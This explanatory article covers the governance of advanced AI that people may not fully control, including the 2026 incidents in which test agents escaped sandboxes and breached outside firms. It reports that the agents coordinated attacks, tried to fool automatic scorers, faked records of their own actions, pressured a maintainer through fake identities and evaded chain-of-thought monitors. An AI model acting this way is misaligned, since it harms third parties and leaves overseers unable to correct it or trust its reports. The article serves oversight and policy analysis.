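# Governing advanced AI systems that people may not fully control

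## What governing AI without full control means

Advanced AI governance is the study and making of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use powerful AI systems. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* gives roughly this definition and adds that the field's purpose is to help the world choose what role such systems will play in its future. Legislators have mostly written laws about machines on the assumption that somebody is in charge of them. When something goes wrong with a car or a factory, for example, a court looks for the driver or operator. Part of the field deals with cases where this assumption holds only partly, because the people nominally in charge of an AI system have limited ability to direct, correct or stop it.

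Some scholars and campaigners argue that governments should ban, halt or slow the development of AI that people could not control. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a prohibition now, before another warning shot. Others want to change laws and institutions in advance so that they still work if control turns out to be incomplete.

### The basic terms

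An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools or accounts, with little human direction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines it in nearly the same way. For example, a shopkeeper is using an agent if she gives a program a payment card and tells it to keep the shelves full, and the program then compares suppliers, places orders, pays and files the invoices without anyone approving each step. She is not using one if she only asks a chatbot which flour is cheapest.

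Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (The White House uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly, as a name for all AI.) In chess, no grandmaster can beat the best programs, and grandmasters cannot always explain why a program's move was right. Superintelligence would put experts in law, science and diplomacy in the same position. The capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and the people or bodies overseeing it. It can cause trouble even when the AI is far from superintelligent, such as when a town clerk approves a tax calculation that nobody in the office could redo.

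Control is people's practical ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. A right to switch the system off is not enough if nobody on duty knows how to do it. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what anyone authorised and people cannot promptly correct or stop it. For example, a shopkeeper has lost control of an AI purchasing program if the shopkeeper cancels its card on Friday and it keeps ordering flour on credit until Monday.

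The remaining terms come from law and politics. Accountability means that an identifiable party must disclose what was done, justify it, and face consequences. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes this three-part scheme from the scholar Mark Bovens and illustrates it with central banks, which publish minutes, testify before legislatures, and have governors politicians can replace. Justification and consequences both depend on disclosure, which is why Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, treats AI that people cannot monitor as a threat to accountability.

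Under the rule of law, those with power exercise it under general, public rules that courts can enforce against everyone, including the state. For example, a taxpayer can take the tax office to court over a wrong bill and win. Democratic legitimacy is the right to exercise public power, based on citizens' authorisation and their ability to contest and revoke it. A town council that sets bus fares has democratic legitimacy because residents can object to the fares and vote the council out. If the council hands the fares to software that no one at the town hall may overrule, the fares might improve, but residents can no longer change them by objecting or by electing a new council.

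Finally, a legal person is an entity that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and so is a bakery that trades as a limited company. The bakery can sign a lease and owe rent, and the landlord can sue it. Lawyers call an entity like the bakery, which the law creates for practical purposes, a juristic person.

### Control comes in degrees

Directing, correcting and stopping are separate abilities, and people can have one without the others. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, one of the *AI Act Documents*, draws the same distinction, describing loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the shop, directing means that the program buys only from local suppliers when the owner tells it to. Correcting means that the owner finds a fault, such as over-ordering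 before holidays, changes the settings, and the change holds. Stopping means that the orders end when the owner says so, including any that a second copy of the program is placing.

An owner may be able to stop a program that nobody has managed to correct. Conversely, a hospital might direct and correct its scheduling system every day but be unable to stop it, because the staff who once did the work by hand have left. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for the large-scale form of this, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that their control erodes without any system resisting them. People may also give control away on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system among the routes to losing control.

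Losses of control can differ as much in how bad they are as in how they come about. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and defines three bands. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction. The axes use an arbitrary scale, with economic impact as a proxy for harm, and the boundaries between bands are not meant to be exact. The bands are useful mainly because they distinguish brief disruptions from human extinction, when "loss of control" could refer to either.

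Official definitions do not agree on which bands count. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, while the Code of Practice does not require that the loss be irreversible. A 2025 bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" among its scenarios. On a literal reading, that covers a program that buys rye when told to buy wheat, unless the bill's closing words about harm to humanity qualify the whole list. Legislators who attach duties to the term have to choose a definition. The widest would overwhelm officials with trivial cases, while the narrowest would delay the duties until little could be done. Other industries do not use the term consistently either. Stix and colleagues found it applied to an aircraft leaving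 its flight path, a car swerving and a leak of personal data.

How much control people have over an AI system depends on where they deploy it as well as on what it is. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them, and it is deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Officials can do little directly about the first two, but they can do a good deal about the third by limiting what the system can access and requiring human approval for certain actions. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that for many routes to catastrophe, control over critical actions and access to critical knowledge are decisive and intelligence is secondary. Its argument rests on the fact that physical work, such as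 running an experiment or constructing a building, takes time however intelligent the planner is. The paper concedes that this limit does not apply to purely digital work.

### From Turing to OpenAI: a short history

People worried about losing control of machines long before today's AI systems existed. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in the novel *Erewhon*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, cites the lecture. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with afterwards, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The less able people are to correct and stop a system,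 the closer to perfect their directions have to be.

A few years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual activity designs still better machines. Good thought this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) inverts Good's hypothesis and asks whether people can keep improving their own capacity to harness AI, chiefly by inventing institutions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together as what he called the control problem. Self-preservation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system might pursue both and come into conflict with human oversight.

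In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to a yearly limit on the growth of capability. They also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit every effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. Systems below the threshold would not need licences or audits. Finally, they said researchers had to find a way to make superintelligence safe, which they called an open question. They wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that they did not yet know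 how to design a mechanism for it.

The post also explained why OpenAI was building the technology. Besides citing the expected benefits, the three founders argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They said the rewards were enormous, the cost fell every year and the number of developers was growing, so a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. The argument has persisted, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in its conclusion.

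As a first step, the post suggested that companies voluntarily adopt parts of the future agency's rules. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, which Bilge (2026) wrote with Andrea Miotti for the campaign group ControlAI, gives a critical account of how that has gone. OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its systems had "critical" hacking capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. Soon afterwards, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dismantled the team that assesses such thresholds.

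### The argument for preparation

Much of the case for readying institutions is already present in the 2023 post. Set out in full, it has five steps.

1. Developers may build very capable AI, possibly superintelligence.
2. People's control over it may be incomplete.
3. Efforts to prevent it may fail.
4. Laws and institutions change slowly.
5. Governments must therefore ready them in advance.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical, so evidence can make them more or less likely. Step 5 is a value judgement and does not follow from the other four alone.

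Few people dispute that developers are trying to build such systems. *The Problem* (2024) begins from the leading companies' stated goal of AI that can do anything a human can do. It is a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if developers succeed this decade. Rost cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, and notes that such estimates have been moving earlier. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan objects to claims that such systems are inevitable, calling this a story that technology leaders tell to make themselves indispensable. O'Sullivan may well be right about the leaders, but the objection does not refute step 1, which claims only that developers may build such systems.

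Step 2 is true in the weak sense that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states this, and incidents in 2026 bore it out. The stronger claim, that people could lose control permanently, is contested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the evidence so far concerns component abilities such as resisting shutdown and does not establish that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

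People disagree most sharply about step 3, which is a forecast about politics more than about machines. In *Chapter 8* of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) denies that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and proposes a way to prevent it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, takes the middle view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it, ideally until 2040, so that the world is ready when it comes.

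*Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that AI adoption threatens to outpace regulators, who also know less than the developers they regulate. Governments can sometimes legislate quickly, as when the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week. But ministers could use those emergency powers because hospitals, courts and police forces already existed to carry them out, and no legislature can create a trained inspectorate that quickly.

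These four steps support "must" only if being caught unready would be worse than preparing for something that may never happen. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about that, and about how much control is enough, which no experiment will settle. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. One way to ease the dilemma is to sort the tasks by urgency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses which preparations can wait, and includes designing institutions for new areas of governance among those to start early.

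Governing AI without full control does not require giving up on prevention. Rost, who examines whether humans could hold a superintelligent authority to account, writes that preventing unsafe superintelligence and governing in case prevention fails "are not mutually exclusive", and holds that responsible preparation requires both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a reason to keep the tasks distinct. Preventing a dangerous action, interrupting a cascade already under way and keeping the capacity to recover each need their own evidence of effectiveness, so success at one does not prove readiness for the others. Prevention and preparation can still conflict in practice, because ministers have limited money and attention, and a government that visibly prepares for uncontrolled AI may make it easier for developers to build it.

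### The decisions an official faces

A legislator or public official who takes the problem seriously has to make a series of decisions, each of which depends in part on the ones before it:

1. How much control do people have over the AI systems now in use, and how would anyone know?
2. Should the state ban or halt the most dangerous development, prepare for the failure of such restraint, or do both?
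3. Who must report an AI system that is out of control, and who has the power and the means to stop it?
4. Who answers for the harm when an AI system acts on its own?
5. How can the law bind AI agents themselves, as well as the people behind them?
6. Should an AI system ever be a legal person, or run a company that is one?
7. Which public powers may a democracy hand over to AI systems, and on what terms can it take them back?

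## Judging how much control people have over AI systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. The incidents are useful to officials because investigators could compare what the agents did with what the testers had authorised. They also show how long people took to notice a problem, which matters because people cannot correct or stop an agent until they know something is wrong.

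Developers run these tests to learn how dangerous a model could be before they release it. They give an agent a hacking exercise, usually inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. They also switch off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the model's full ability.

### The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, contained 898 exercises. In each, an agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw and was told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had not authorised the agents to use the internet or to communicate with one another. They could fetch software packages only from an internal store.

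According to a later OpenAI technical report, on 8 July agents began exploiting previously unknown flaws in that store to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with the help of login credentials that users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for the company's live service and downloaded four private code repositories.

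Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

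Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent running on an unknown model. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. By then, it had been twelve days since the agents first reached the internet and a week since the break-in ended.

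OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic knocked the package store offline, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

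OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood the problem. It reported that the whole family of models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. It still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to add that agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

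### The British test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. The agents did not have to escape to reach the internet, because the testers had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. The testers had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

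In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used fake identities it had created to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

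Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. These figures don't measure how often either model would act this way in ordinary use. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable without going out of bounds. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and public instructions that later agents found and reused.

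The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, but UK AISI's security team only noticed on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. UK AISI found no resulting harm and partly credits outsiders. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

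### The Anthropic and Meta cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had authorised the models to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, because Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look.

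In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

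Nobody noticed any of this at the time. Anthropic found the runs on 23 and 24 July, although the earliest of these dated from April, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. In September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a seventh run, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies have to report an incident only once they know about it, and that almost no other developer could afford such a search.

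Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another firm and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had let the model onto the internet, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular said the fault was the same as in Anthropic's tests and, as The News reported, denied that there had been any "sandbox escape". The misconfiguration explains how the model got out, but an official would also want to know how long it could have continued. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and real-time detection of anomalies in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

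### Grading an incident

Officials need some way to compare cases like these. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. The institute (IST), a think tank, lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its Loss of Control Risk Schema then sets six levels:

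- **Level 0:** AI systems operate normally and nobody has observed any of the indicators.
- **Level 1:** Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** There are isolated incidents in production, meaning in live systems, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** Multiple production incidents show a consistent pattern across different deployments or uses.
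- **Level 4:** Production incidents are widespread, three or more indicators converge in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm occurs.
- **Level 5:** Control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures do not work, and harm occurs at scale with few ways to contain it.

The Hugging Face breach meets the description of Level 2. The agents reached networks and used credentials that nobody had authorised them to use, which fits the Institute for Security and Technology's definition of unauthorised resource acquisition. Level 1 does not fit because the agents started in a controlled test but ended up in another company's live systems. Level 3 requires multiple incidents, so this breach alone cannot reach it, though it might when combined with the Anthropic and Meta cases.

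Level 4 is harder to rule out. The breach was not a widespread production problem, but it arguably meets the other three conditions. IST's analysts found unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation in it. Wijk and colleagues later found evidence of deception, in at least 96 transcripts where agents had faked the record of their own actions. This was also a form of concealment, although the fakes they found were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. Hugging Face also suffered modest but measurable harm.

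The summary of the schema by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) does not state whether an incident must meet all the Level 4 conditions or only one. If it must meet them all, the breach stays at Level 2, where IST placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), three weeks before Wijk and colleagues published. That seems the better reading, since Level 4 as a whole describes a problem across many live systems. But IST found three indicators in the AISI case alone, which would put that case at Level 4 if one condition were enough. A legislator who attached duties to these levels would have to specify how the conditions combine.

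A bigger limitation of the schema for judging control is that it mostly grades what AI systems do, and explicitly covers whether people can stop them only at Level 5. Two simple measurements would fill much of this gap: the time from the first unauthorised act to its discovery, and the time from discovery until every copy has stopped. AISI took about three days for the first and an hour for the second. OpenAI took twelve days to discover the breach and nine more to find the last version of the model. Anthropic took months to discover its problem, but suspended its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. All three took longer to discover the problem than to respond to it. An official could ask any developer for both figures, and for a drill that tests them.

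### Whether any system "went rogue"

Some observers attribute these incidents more to human carelessness than to uncontrollable AI. An article in The National Interest (2026) argues that, in the OpenAI case, people lowered the safety limits, designed the sandbox, and supplied the tool that led to the internet, and it calls each of these decisions "reviewable and preventable". The Next Web similarly concludes that the places where developers remove a model's restraints are less secure than people assumed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face case, in which the victim announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

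Good evidence supports the containment reading. ExploitGym has 898 exercises, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that has days to spend on an impossible task has good reason to look for a way around it. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that its customers get. Anthropic thinks that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

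Nothing in the investigations suggests that any agent "went rogue" in the sense of pursuing aims of its own. They were all trying to complete, or appear to complete, their assigned tasks. But several did go rogue in the sense of going beyond what people had authorised despite signs that this was wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, and joined in anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. UK AISI likewise reports that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

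Anthropic changed its mind on this point. In July it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements at face value. The company then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model wrote more often that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

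The reruns also made the good behaviour look less reliable. The research model that had stopped on its own went on attacking in most of its reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Both readings are partly right, and they call for different remedies. Better isolation would probably have prevented most of the harm. But if agents look for ways out, a sandbox has to withstand deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and OpenAI's sandbox failed because of flaws that nobody knew about. Newer models are not reliably safer. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But UK AISI (2026) found that in simulations, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra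 carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Whether people can still see what agents are doing

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The events of 2026 exposed weaknesses in all three.

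Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could misbehave this badly. The company's tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

Monitoring often relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI believes that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a similar monitor that Anthropic tried on its own incidents missed the most worrying one. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor, itself an AI system, to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

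AISI's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* suggests that chain-of-thought monitoring will become less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, newer models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. These experiments measure what models can do on request, so they do not show that models hide their reasoning unprompted. AISI also concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

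Investigators have a related problem. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Yet they judged that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI. This is an example of the capability gap, because they could not check the evidence themselves and had to rely on a model that might not be trustworthy.

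Test results sometimes lead a developer to hold back a model. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision suggests that OpenAI's tests can detect some of these problems and that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost because of them.

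OpenAI's release decision is weaker evidence about control in general. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so the public had to rely on its judgement at every stage. A decision about release also does not cover internal use. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so an official who asked only about products on the market would have missed it.

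### Two arguments that control must fail

So far the evidence is about particular systems and the people running them. Some researchers argue that control must fail once AI becomes capable enough, however much the engineering improves.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base their argument on computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot work out. To contain a superintelligence safely, they reason, people would need a procedure that can tell in advance whether running a program will harm anyone. They prove that no such procedure can work for every program:

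1. Suppose there were a checker, Harm(P, x), that always correctly answered whether program P would harm people when run on input x.
2. Take any harmless program T and any input i. Write a new program, Q, that runs T on i and does something harmful if T ever finishes.
3. Q harms people exactly when T finishes. By applying the checker to Q, one could therefore find out whether T finishes.
4. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer that question correctly for every T and i. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians call such questions undecidable.
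5. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single checker that is right about all possible programs, but it does not show that any particular program is uncheckable. A program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly finish, and engineers have proved much harder things about specific software, including the core of an operating system. A regulator also does not need a verdict on every possible program, and could refuse to license any system whose developer cannot demonstrate that it is safe. This policy would reject some harmless systems, but it would be consistent with Turing's theorem.

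People can also control a system without predicting everything it will do. A time limit stops a program whether or not it would ever have finished by itself, and a hospital can cut off an agent's access to patient records without knowing what the agent would have done with them. Such limits can fail, but OpenAI's sandbox failed because of flaws in particular software, which OpenAI could repair, and not because of the halting problem.

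The proof does not depend on how capable a system is. It applies equally to the software of the 1950s, much of which people controlled perfectly well, so it cannot show that control gets harder as AI improves. The theorem does give officials a reason to distrust anyone selling a universal safety test for AI. In practice, today's large models may also be too complicated for anyone to prove much about them, even where no theorem rules it out.

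Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) holds that meaningful control requires the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. It makes a three-part case that people could not keep these powers over a superintelligence, and would end up handing power to it instead of gaining power from it.

The first argument is that control is adversarial. A system pursuing a goal has reason to get around whatever blocks it, and people would lose that contest against a system that is faster and better at strategy. The Hugging Face breach supports the premise, since the agents did not need rebellious aims to start working against their restrictions. It is less clear that the more capable side must win, because the outcome also depends on what each side has access to. A prison can hold an inmate who is cleverer than the guards. Nobody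 has tested this against a superintelligence, and people would have to get the containment right before they knew whether it could work.

Aguirre's second argument applies even to a well-intentioned system. If it thinks much faster and more deeply than people do, they cannot follow its decisions well enough for their approval to mean much. This has already happened in a mild form. Within 13 hours, over a weekend, the OpenAI agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's service to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. No committee could have reviewed each step. But the argument is stronger against supervising each decision than against setting limits beforehand or switching a system off, and people might still be able to do both when they can no longer follow its reasoning.

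The third argument is that developers may not use even the controls that work, because competition pushes them to move quickly and delegate more to AI. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over its package store, and AISI admits that it did not revisit its view of internet access quickly enough as models improved. The incidents of 2026 support this argument more directly than the other two. Legislators can also do the most about this problem, because they can change what developers must do before a test begins and the consequences of ignoring an alarm.

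## The case for banning or halting superintelligence

People who propose stricter testing rules assume that developers will keep building more capable systems. Supporters of restraint want governments to stop the most dangerous development, and have drafted laws and a treaty to do so.

### Why supporters want a ban in advance

The case rests on three claims: losing control of a superintelligence could be irreversible, nobody has shown that any method of controlling one would work, and a ban has to come before the system exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) makes all three claims. MIRI's technical governance team presented the paper at a 2026 conference.

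Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most of the harm that people could do with AI as a tool, including mass unemployment and cyberattacks. But people would get no second attempt with an AI system able to disempower them permanently. Safety rules usually improve through accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the faulty part and airlines replace it across their fleets. This method fails if the first accident leaves nobody with the power to change anything.

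Supporters of a ban or halt argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The comparison is loose because these estimates are personal judgements, while nuclear engineers can calculate much of their risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. But the argument would still hold for a 1% chance of extinction, since that is far higher than the risks regulators tolerate elsewhere.

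The second claim is that nobody has demonstrated that a superintelligence could be controlled. This is true, though it does not prove that control is impossible. Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can read its goals off those numbers or edit them to give it better ones. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules. Some developers hope that AI will do the research needed to control its successors. That would require early systems that either have the goal of helping or do useful work under safeguards, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of having such a system.

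The timing of a ban matters because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Before a system exists, governments can concentrate on the large data centres needed to train it. Afterwards they would also have to police everyone who runs a copy, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training. If the system could do AI research, it might also find ways to train its successors on fewer chips. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may therefore find a ban much harder to enforce, which is the best argument for acting on weaker evidence than legislators normally want.

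Together, the three claims justify a ban until somebody demonstrates control, but not a permanent one. Existing proposals differ on this point.

### The statement and the American bills

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed in late 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control. The statement has no legal force and does not appoint anyone to decide when those conditions are met. Governments could argue for years about how many dissenting scientists a "broad" consensus allows.

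In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The ban would be permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it.

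The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline released before they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar propose that the enforcing agency monitor the most advanced systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death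 penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company.

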